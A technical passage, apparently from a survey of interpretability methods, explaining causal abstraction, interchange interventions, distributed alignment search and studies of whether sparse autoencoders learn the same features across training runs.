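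The objective also sets no natural limit on the dictionary's size. If an input activates two elements that point in different directions, a new element in the direction of that input can describe it with a smaller total coefficient, just as (d + l)/√2 did for labradors. With unlimited elements and a very small penalty, the loss is lowest when the dictionary has a separate element for every direction from the SAE's constant offset b′ to a data point. At that extreme, the dictionary simply lists the inputs, and a text about a labrador in the snow no longer shares an element with a text about a labrador on a beach.

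## Concepts as variables of an algorithm the network runs

A dictionary element can help rebuild activation vectors even if nothing later in the network depends on it. Causal abstraction excludes such elements because it requires a concept to affect the network's output just as a variable affects an algorithm's result.

The researcher has to propose the algorithm first and then look for its variables in the network, an order that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Causal abstraction can therefore test a guess about what a network computes, but unlike a sparse autoencoder, it doesn't produce candidate concepts.

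### Algorithms as causal graphs

The standard example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists use to study relational reasoning in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if both pairs match or both pairs differ:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches and stores the result as y₁, then does the same for the second pair and stores the result as y₂. Finally, it checks whether y₁ and y₂ are equal.

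This algorithm is a causal graph with seven variables: four inputs, y₁, y₂ and the answer. Arrows run from each variable to the ones that depend on it, and every variable except the inputs has a mechanism, a rule that computes its value. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a fixed value. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, y₁ is true and y₂ is false, so the answer is False. Setting y₁ to false changes the answer to True without changing the input.

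A neural network is a causal graph too. Its variables are neurons, and its weights determine the mechanisms. Whether a network runs an algorithm therefore depends on how its causal graph is related to the algorithm's.

### From neurons to variables

An abstraction map τ takes a complete state of the network and returns a value for every variable in the algorithm. The basic requirement is that intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm:

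τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i),

where ω(i) is the intervention on the algorithm that corresponds to the intervention i on the network.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that this is too permissive if a researcher can choose ω separately from τ, because it can then relate models that differ in important ways. They derive ω from τ instead. In one of their examples, 99 voters form three groups of 33, and the simpler model contains only each group's total vote. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to fixing its total, but fixing one person's vote has no clear counterpart in the simpler model because the total could still take many values.

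An abstraction is strong if every possible intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network. A strong abstraction is constructive if the value of each variable in the algorithm depends only on that variable's own group of neurons, and the groups do not overlap. Some neurons may belong to no group.

The second condition lets a researcher say that a concept is in a particular part of a network. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that aren't constructive, so a high-level description can be causally accurate even though its variables have no separate locations in the network.

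Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate the definition with a network that they wired by hand to solve hierarchical equality. In a simplified version, triangle, square and pentagon are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The first hidden layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

Let p = h₁ + h₂, the distance between the first two objects, and q = h₃ + h₄, the distance between the last two. The rest of the network computes |p − q| − 0.99(p + q) and outputs True if the result is zero or less.

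The neurons h₁ and h₂ are both zero exactly when the first pair matches, so together they correspond to y₁. Likewise, h₃ and h₄ correspond to y₂. To turn the network into the algorithm, we ignore the neurons in the next layer, merge each pair of neurons into one variable, and merge that variable's many values into "match" and "differ". Geiger and colleagues prove that these three operations are enough to produce any alignment of this kind.

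### Swapping one part of the state

An interchange intervention tests such a claim. The researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces one part of its state with the values that part has on a source input. For example, Geiger and colleagues use (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) as the base input and (square, triangle, triangle, triangle) as the source input.

| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Final number | Answer |
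|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | False |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | False |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −1.98 | True |

The algorithm also outputs True, because with y₁ from the source and y₂ from the base, both pairs count as different. The example is a good test because the answer is False for both original inputs, so the network can't output True by copying the source's answer.

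Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. With three shapes there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source. When h₁ and h₂ are swapped together, the outputs match every time, so the IIA is 100%.

Suppose a researcher thought that h₁ alone held y₁. This neuron is zero when the first number is smaller than the second, so it misses half of the cases in which the pair differs. Its IIA is still 67%, but an IIA means little without a baseline. Here, leaving the network unchanged would already score 56%, because the base and the source often agree about the first pair.

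IIA is also an average, so it can hide rare failures. Beckers and co-authors instead score an approximate abstraction by its worst case, and Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation on some inputs. Researchers mostly report IIA, which is much easier to estimate by sampling than the worst case.

### Variables spread across neurons

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Consider a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1, adapted from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It has two neurons,

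h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers True if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), an algorithm that stores the two inputs separately would output True after its first input is replaced with the source's. But copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which makes the network output False, so h₁ doesn't hold the first input.

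The network contains the variable, but in rotated coordinates. The two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back recovers the inputs. In the recovered coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), and replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating this by 20 degrees gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network answers True.

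The distributed version of causal abstraction allows for this with an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-expresses activations. Researchers apply φ to the base and source activations, replace the base coordinates assigned to a variable with the corresponding source coordinates, apply φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the network. The network implements the algorithm, relative to φ, if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the re-expressed network. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), some coordinates may also be left over for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

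### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right rotation in advance for a trained network. Earlier methods tried one group of neurons after another. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds a rotation by gradient descent:

1. Train the network on the task, then keep its weights fixed.
2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the algorithm with the variable swapped and record its answer as the label.
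3. Choose a layer of the network and a number of dimensions k for the variable.
4. Multiply the activation vectors for both inputs by an orthogonal matrix Q, which can rotate or reflect them but keeps lengths and angles the same. Replace the first k entries of the base vector with those of the source vector.
5. Undo the rotation with Qᵀ and let the network compute its output.
6. Adjust Q to bring the output closer to the label, and repeat.

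Researchers then measure the IIA, preferably on new pairs, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does. They can try several values of k or learn k during the search with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied to the language model Alpaca.

In the original experiments, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on hierarchical equality, with random vectors as objects. DAS found both equality relations in the first layer with an IIA of 1.00, while the best neuron groups from a brute-force search reached 0.60. DAS used eight of the layer's 16 dimensions for each relation to get the perfect score. With one dimension for each, it scored 0.88.

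An alternative algorithm that stores the first object's identity scored no more than 0.55 in any layer, compared with 0.50 for chance. A search within the subspace that represents "x₁ = x₂" didn't find the first object's identity either. The networks therefore seemed to store whether the objects matched without storing the objects themselves in the same place.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. For example, "in a taxi" implies "in a car". DAS aligned a 256-dimensional subspace with the variable for whether one word implies the other, again with an IIA of 1.00. But a further search split that subspace into one part for each word, with an IIA of 0.98. The subspace held the two words, and later layers could still compute the relation from them. A perfect IIA for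 a variable therefore doesn't show that the network has already computed the variable at that point.

These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the search's training data. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the task. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. A high IIA in a wide layer should therefore be compared with the IIA of an untrained network of the same size.

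### What the definition fixes

A claim that a network has a concept is incomplete unless it specifies an algorithm and an alignment map. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues therefore treat a feature's faithfulness as a property of the algorithm, network and map together. They also distinguish a feature's input side, which determines the feature's value for each input, from its output side, which determines how that value affects the output. A probe tests only the input side, and steering tests only the output side.

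DAS can determine a subspace at best, because the swap copies everything in the subspace at once. If Qₖ contains the first k rows of Q, the activation vector after the swap is

h′ = h_base + QₖᵀQₖ(h_source − h_base).

Rotating the axes inside the subspace replaces Qₖ with UQₖ, where U is any k × k orthogonal matrix. Since

(UQₖ)ᵀ(UQₖ) = QₖᵀUᵀUQₖ = QₖᵀQₖ,

the swap is exactly the same. In the 256-dimensional subspace from the BERT experiment, this leaves 32,640 free parameters. Nonlinear changes of coordinates inside the subspace have no effect either, as long as they are invertible. This is the same freedom as in blockwise identifiability, so an axis that a researcher picks from such a subspace has no special status.

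Restricting φ to rotations adds a geometric assumption, because the swap then leaves everything at right angles to the subspace as it was in the base. But a change of coordinates can alter right angles without altering the network's predictions. If every activation vector h becomes Ah, the map Q must become QA⁻¹ to make the same swap, and QA⁻¹ usually isn't a rotation. A rotation that works in one network may therefore have no counterpart among the rotations of an equivalent network. Allowing all invertible linear maps avoids this problem but gives the search more freedom to fit.

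The definition allows more than one algorithm to pass the test. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Every network implements the trivial algorithm that goes straight from input to output, and a network that stores both y₁ and y₂ also implements a version that stores only y₁ and computes the rest in the final step. In the original DAS experiment, this simpler version reached an IIA of 0.99. It doesn't conflict with the fuller algorithm because it only leaves out a variable.

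Incompatible algorithms for the same network would be a bigger problem. The results on latent factors include theorems that limit the alternatives, but causal abstraction comes with no such theorem, and researchers have aligned many different algorithms to the same network.

### Probes, dictionaries and steering in the same framework

Geiger and colleagues argue in *Causal Abstraction* that the other methods also propose ways to divide up a network's activations. Interchange interventions can then test all these proposals by the same standard.

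A linear probe is the simplest case. Its weights span a small subspace, and one can rotate the activation space so that the first few coordinates span it. Swapping the values of those coordinates between inputs tests whether the network uses them as described in the algorithm.

With a sparse autoencoder, the encoder replaces φ and the decoder replaces φ⁻¹. The researcher still has to choose which dictionary elements correspond to a variable, for example by learning a mask. The substitution is exact only if the autoencoder reconstructs every activation vector perfectly. Real autoencoders don't, so part of any change in the output may come from reconstruction error rather than the swap. A standard control is to pass the base activations through the autoencoder without swapping anything.

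Ablation means deleting or overwriting part of the activations to see whether an ability disappears. In the framework, this corresponds to an algorithm with one on-off variable for whether the concept has been erased. Such an experiment can show that the network needs the concept, but not how it uses the concept's different values.

Steering is less informative than interchange about how a network normally works. If an interchange analysis succeeds, the researcher can control the network through the variable, but being able to control a network through a variable doesn't imply that the network normally uses it. Suppose one coordinate of the activations equals 5 on every input, and raising it to 15 makes the model write angrily. A steering vector that adds 10 then works. Swapping in the coordinate's value from another input has no effect, because it replaces 5 with 5, and the coordinate can't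 explain why the model writes angrily about some inputs and calmly about others. Geiger and colleagues can still describe steering as causal abstraction by including such additions among the allowed interventions, but they say the result may show how to control a network's reasoning without showing how the network reasons.

### When does a network implement an algorithm?

Long before researchers could edit activations, philosophers debated when a physical system implements a computation. In the simplest account, it does so if one can match its states to the computation's states in the right order. Putnam and Searle objected that this condition is far too easy to meet. If a rock passes through enough states, one can label them after the fact as the steps of almost any program. Chalmers replied that the system must have separate parts whose causal relations match the program's, including what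 would have happened under other conditions.

According to Geiger and colleagues in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a system implements an algorithm if some allowed alignment map re-expresses the system so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of it. This account depends heavily on which maps are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm for its task.

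A small circuit with four binary inputs shows what an odd map can do. One part, d₁, records whether the first pair of inputs matches, but no other part uses the result. Another part, d₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The circuit never seems to check separately whether the second pair matches.

Yet one can define y₁ as d₁, and y₂ as true exactly when d₁ and d₂ are equal. This recovers y₂ because d₂ is true exactly when y₁ and y₂ agree. In these variables the circuit follows the hierarchical equality algorithm perfectly. But to change "the first pair matches" to false, one now has to replace the rule for d₂, so that it gives true exactly when the second pair differs, as well as overwrite the stored value of d₁ with 0.

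Many people would deny that this circuit runs the algorithm. One could exclude it by allowing only "natural" maps, or by requiring an independent theory of what each part represents. Geiger and colleagues instead accept that it implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives exact control over the circuit and one can change either variable without changing the other. They require more than this for an explanation, so an algorithm that a system implements may still be a poor explanation of what the system does.

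Their reason is that researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and almost always want to predict what it will do on new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child uses the general algorithm and can tell up from down, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the child's internal state represents sameness only for some kinds of object.

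Testing alignment maps on new inputs lets researchers choose between them without assuming that concepts must be linear. A map that fits the test inputs through a contrived rule is unlikely to work on new ones, while a map that follows the way the system encodes information is more likely to. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence from Huang and co-authors, who used only linear maps and found that locating causal variables helped to predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers might receive the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The appropriate maps may still differ between tasks, or between brains and artificial networks, and a map that works on one set of new inputs may fail on another.

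Prediction also matters for deciding when a network is wrong. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. Suppose a network treats one particular pair of different faces as a match and so answers wrongly. A researcher could say that the network runs the simple algorithm and misrepresents this pair, or could write the exception into the algorithm, so that the network implements it perfectly and misrepresents nothing. IIA is higher for the version with the exception. To say that the network made a mistake, the researcher needs some other reason to prefer the simpler algorithm, such as better predictions on new inputs.

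## Whether retraining a sparse autoencoder gives the same features

The theorems on sparse dictionaries guarantee a unique dictionary only under conditions that trained SAEs don't meet. Researchers have therefore tested uniqueness by training SAEs repeatedly on the same activations and checking whether the same features appear each time. A feature that appears in only one run probably depends more on that run than on the model.

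### Changing only the random seed

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations from one layer of Pythia-160M, in the same order, and changed only the seed. Each SAE's dictionary had 32,768 elements.

The elements of a dictionary come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair them up across training runs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the dictionary elements and once on the encoder's directions, and counted an element as shared if it got the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of the elements were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 elements trained on Llama 3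 8B, the figure was 30%.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so even "shared" elements can differ noticeably. But chance doesn't explain the matches, because in 768 dimensions the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given element would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. About 35% of the elements in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every element had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some elements must recur in most runs and others in almost none.

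Many of the elements without a counterpart still look meaningful. A language model described one, for example, as responding to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting the element's activity. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Retraining may therefore fail to recover a feature even when that feature is interpretable.

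The overlap grew with longer training but shrank with larger dictionaries and with more active elements per input. Paulo and Belrose attribute the incomplete overlap to the loss having many local optima, and conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

### The case that consistency is achievable

Song and colleagues argue that this conclusion is too pessimistic. They score two dictionaries of m elements by

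(1/m) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′_π(i))|,

where π is the one-to-one pairing that gives the highest total. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries differ only in the order, sign and length of their elements. With 16,384 elements and activations from Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs reached 0.80.

The 0.80 is compatible with the 42% because the first is an average similarity and the second is a share above a threshold. If 70% of the elements had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.4, the average would be 0.80 even though 30% had no good match. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and picked the most consistent settings for each design. Their 0.80 is therefore closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what a researcher should expect from a typical SAE.

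Agreement depended strongly on how often a feature was active. The rarest features, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51, while the most common had 0.96. Features with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of paired features' descriptions from 1 to 10, giving an average of 8.3 to the pairs with the most similar directions and 1.7 to those with the least similar.

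The score is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated random dictionaries would score by chance. In the small artificial test in eight dimensions, the L1 SAE scored 0.63 against the true dictionary. A rough calculation puts the chance score for dictionaries of that size at about 0.6, because random directions are often close together in so few dimensions. The L1 SAE may have learned almost nothing. For the Pythia dictionaries, chance would give only about 0.15, so their score of 0.80 shows real agreement.

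Two SAEs can also both be close to the true features and still disagree. In another simulation, Song and colleagues gave the SAE 160 elements for 80 true features. The learned dictionaries matched the true one with a score of 0.95 but matched each other with a score of only 0.77, because the spare elements allowed several equally good ways to represent the same feature. With 80 elements for 800 true features, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers can't choose the right dictionary size in advance.

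Researchers disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK among the best, whereas Paulo and Belrose found L1 SAEs more stable. The largest study so far supports Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and compared several other designs. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if this happened in at most 5%.

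| SAE | Active elements per input | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The L1 SAE is much more stable but reconstructs the activations less well. Part of the disagreement may come from rare features. Song and colleagues' L1 SAE had many elements that were almost never active, which lowered its average.

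### Splitting and absorption

Like the random seed, the dictionary size is an arbitrary choice that the researcher has to make. A larger dictionary doesn't simply add features to those in a smaller one.

In feature splitting, several specific elements in a larger dictionary replace one general element in a smaller one. Bricken and co-authors found that an element for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate elements for letters, digits and encoded text. Both dictionaries could be correct, as a map of countries and a map of provinces can both be correct.

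Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether some dictionary size might give a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 elements each, and moved elements from larger SAEs into smaller ones. An element was novel if adding it reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error. If the error increased, the smaller SAE already had that information and the new element was duplicating it.

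Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they treated an element as novel if its cosine similarity to every element in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Small dictionaries are incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 elements in the second-smallest dictionary were missing from the smallest by this rule. One missing element responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE was noticeably worse at reconstructing activations for text containing that phrase.

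Large dictionaries have the opposite problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE can describe a blue square with one element for "blue" and one for "square". An SAE with nine elements can have one for each combination. It can then describe every input with a single element, but its elements don't show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

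Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the dictionary elements of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 elements and reconstructed each of the first SAE's 49,152 elements from about four of its own. It broke an element for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of an element's parts picked the correct element from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

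The parts resembled the elements of ordinary SAEs of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries contain combinations of the elements of small ones. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts may not fully capture an Einstein element. It's also unclear whether the parts are more fundamental, because they come from a sparse autoencoder too, and another size or seed might give different ones.

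Absorption is a more harmful version of splitting. A general element, such as the one for words starting with S, still looks general but misses cases that a more specific element covers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this with the first letters of words, which anyone can check. In one SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, they traced how the "starts with S" element missed the word "short" because the element for "short" covered it instead.

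The "short" element's direction was only slightly similar to the direction a probe found for words starting with S, about a fifth as similar as the main element's. But the "short" element was about five times as active on "short" as the main element was on other words starting with S, so it added about as much of the probe's direction. Deleting the "short" element made the model much worse at naming the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the element that pointed along the probe's direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

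Someone who looked only at examples where the "starts with S" element was active would miss its errors, which are words starting with S that don't activate it. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not solve the problem.

### The same dictionary with different codes

Most of these studies compare dictionaries. But interpreting a particular text also requires its code, which the dictionary alone doesn't always determine.

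In their work on identifiable SAEs, Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary with two different pairs of elements in the same plane. The idea works in two dimensions with

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.89, 0.45), d₄ = (0.45, 0.89).

The activation vector (1, 1) equals d₁ + d₂, but it is also about 0.75d₃ + 0.75d₄. One encoder can always use d₁ and d₂, and another can always use d₃ and d₄. The two encoders share a dictionary, reconstruct every vector in the plane equally well and use at most two elements at a time, yet they never activate the same element. This is a worst case and doesn't show that trained dictionaries are this ambiguous.

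To rule out such cases, Nelson and colleagues use an approximate restricted isometry property that only has to hold for combinations of elements that occur in the data. For any two inputs, the dictionary must roughly preserve the length of every code that uses only elements active on at least one of them.

This is much easier to measure than the full property. For a set S of unit-length elements, let G be the table of their dot products with one another. The measure is

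R(S) = tr(G²)/|S| − 1,

which is the sum of an element's squared cosine similarities to the others in the set, averaged over the elements. It is zero if all the elements are at right angles. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions it would be about 0.10. Nelson and colleagues measured 0.18 for a TopK SAE trained on Pythia-160M, so its elements overlapped more than random ones would.

Under Nelson and colleagues' near-uniqueness theorem, the remaining differences between two SAEs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. When they later formalised the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, they found that their assumption about how varied the codes must be was too weak. They replaced it with a stronger one, and the result still held.

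They then changed the standard TopK SAE in three steps. AbsTopK keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values, so coefficients can be negative and the dictionary no longer needs pairs of opposite elements. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a training penalty on R(S). The multistep iSAE also refines its code five times instead of computing it in a single pass.

For each design, they compared runs with different seeds. Dictionary similarity in the table is the average similarity of paired elements. Code overlap is the number of elements active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

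| SAE | Dictionary similarity, artificial data | Code overlap, artificial data | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M | Code overlap, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Multistep iSAE | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the noiseless artificial data, the changes nearly solved the problem. On Pythia-160M, the multistep version had the lowest reconstruction error of the four but was slightly less consistent than the TopK SAE it was meant to improve on. AbsTopK, the simplest change, gave the best results.

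Even a code overlap of 0.63 means two runs agree on only about 31 of the 40 active elements for a typical token. For the TopK SAE, they agree on about 23.

Nelson and colleagues think the main remaining obstacle is optimisation, with training getting stuck in different places, though they add that the SAEs may be too small. Unlike the artificial data, the activations may also have no exact sparse dictionary. When they made the artificial data slightly more realistic by letting the true elements cluster together, the similarity for the multistep version fell to 0.93.

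Another test suggests that part of the agreement on Pythia-160M comes from the encoders. Nelson and colleagues recomputed the codes for the AbsTopK dictionaries with a standard greedy algorithm. On the artificial data this raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.91, so the simple encoder had been reducing it. On Pythia-160M it lowered the overlap from 0.63 to 0.40. Encoders with the same simple form may choose similar codes even where the dictionary allows several.

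### Training on more data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured how consistency depends on the amount of training data. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared element to compare SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

With more training data, the share of elements that matched the reference rose from 2% to 17% and then to 29% for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, and from 28% to 47% for an L1 SAE. The reconstructions were already close to the reference at small budgets, so a researcher who watched only reconstruction error might stop training long before the features had settled. Scores for automatically written descriptions didn't improve steadily with more data.

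These figures may overstate how well independent runs would agree. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. With 16,384 or more positions, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose point out a similar problem with the published Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from the same seed, so apparent agreement between SAEs for different layers may partly reflect their common starting point.

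More data doesn't seem to eliminate the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Increasing the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 elements had mixed effects. It reduced the unstable share from 8% to 5% in one layer of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in a layer of Pythia-160M.

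### Agreement on subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in different runs, though individually different, tend to lie in the same part of activation space. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable features described another SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did.

To show how this could happen, they built an artificial example in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in unrelated directions and 20 more that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 features in nearly every run, but a typical feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of a few well-spread directions can rebuild any point in a plane, so each run found the plane but used different directions to represent it.

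This is blockwise identifiability. It would be a good outcome if the groups were small and each corresponded to one concept. For example, two SAEs might learn different directions in the plane that contains the circle of weekdays, but researchers could still agree on the plane.

The subspace that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 is far larger. By their measure, the unstable features spread over 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, and the stable features over about 80%. Fixing a 450-dimensional subspace but not the directions inside it leaves about 200,000 free parameters, and the subspace is too large to represent any one concept. Agreement on the subspace shows that unstable features aren't pure noise, but it doesn't give researchers a replacement for them. Gerasimov and colleagues say their evidence doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

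A better defence of SAEs is that the unstable features matter less. Removing stable features hurt the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less than half as often, and their descriptions were more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group and 32% of the stable group. But the effects of removal were averaged over web text, so a rare, unstable feature could still be important when it is active.

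Researchers can also keep only the features that recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that had recurred most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard SAE and had fewer unstable features. The method requires training several SAEs, and some of the chosen features became less stable during the final training.

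### SAEs on a random network

A network with random weights hasn't learned any concepts, so an SAE trained on it provides a baseline for judging SAEs trained on real models. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised copy of GPT-2. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, as Heap and co-authors had also found for random networks. But the share of features that reappeared when the SAE was retrained collapsed, while SAEs for the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable share across a wide range of similarity thresholds.

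Measuring consistency therefore detects a failure that readable descriptions don't reveal. The result is also evidence against the idea that SAEs find the same features only because they see the same text, since the random network processed text too. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and it shows only that stable features depend on what the network learned in training. Those features could still be distorted versions of the network's concepts.

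### Stable features that are wrong

Different runs can also agree on the wrong features, for example through absorption. Chanin and colleagues built an artificial dataset from four features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that the second feature occurred only with the first, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S".

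The SAE now learned one element that was active when the first feature occurred without the second, and another whose direction was the sum of the two. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, so the result wasn't due to the random seed. Their proof agrees with Dorrell's analysis of strict hierarchies. Better training would therefore make different runs more consistent in learning these elements instead of the true features.

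Matching features from two dictionaries can also respond to the same thing but have different effects on the model. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word, the easiest kind to match between dictionaries. Deleting such a feature usually made the model less likely to produce the word. But the size and persistence of the effect depended on which family of SAEs the feature came from, even for the same language model. In the LlamaScope family, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, apparently because other features carried the same information. In two other families, the model depended much more on the deleted feature. A researcher who used only one family could mistakenly conclude that the feature was necessary, or that it was redundant,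 and repeating the experiment with new seeds might not reveal the mistake.

Chanin and colleagues could detect absorption because they knew the first letter of every word and could train a probe to find it. Researchers rarely have such reliable labels for a concept like deception, which is often why they use SAEs.

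## Whether a successful intervention singles out one variable

Researchers can test whether certain activations hold a variable by replacing them and checking whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. This seems stricter than checking whether retraining produces the same feature, which can happen every time even if the network never uses that feature. But a successful intervention shows that the activations represent the variable only if wrong algorithms and wrong locations would have failed the test, and researchers have found many that pass.

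### Every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and co-authors, reports a search on a network small enough to try every possibility. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler steps produce XOR, such as "at least one is true, but not both" or "only the first is true, or only the second is". Méloux and co-authors counted 56 formulas built from AND, OR and negation that a network of depth three could implement. They wanted to know whether the usual tests would reveal which steps the network takes and which neurons carry them out.

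Of all the possible circuits (sub-networks that still do the task when the rest of the network is removed), 85 computed XOR perfectly. The next step was to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate so that the labels fitted the activations from one layer to the next. There were about 536 ways to do this per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can have several labels because a gate has only two values and an activation can have more. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0 if both are false, 1 if one is true and 2 if both are true. The neuron is an OR gate if activations of 1 and 2 both count as true, and an AND gate if only 2 does. The neurons in later layers rule out some of these labels, but evidently not enough to leave only one.

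In the second search, Méloux and co-authors used interchange interventions to try to match the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms to groups of neurons. They counted a mapping as perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100%. Even after they left out mappings contained in larger ones, 159 perfect mappings remained, with some for each algorithm. A perfect IIA therefore did not determine the algorithm or its location.

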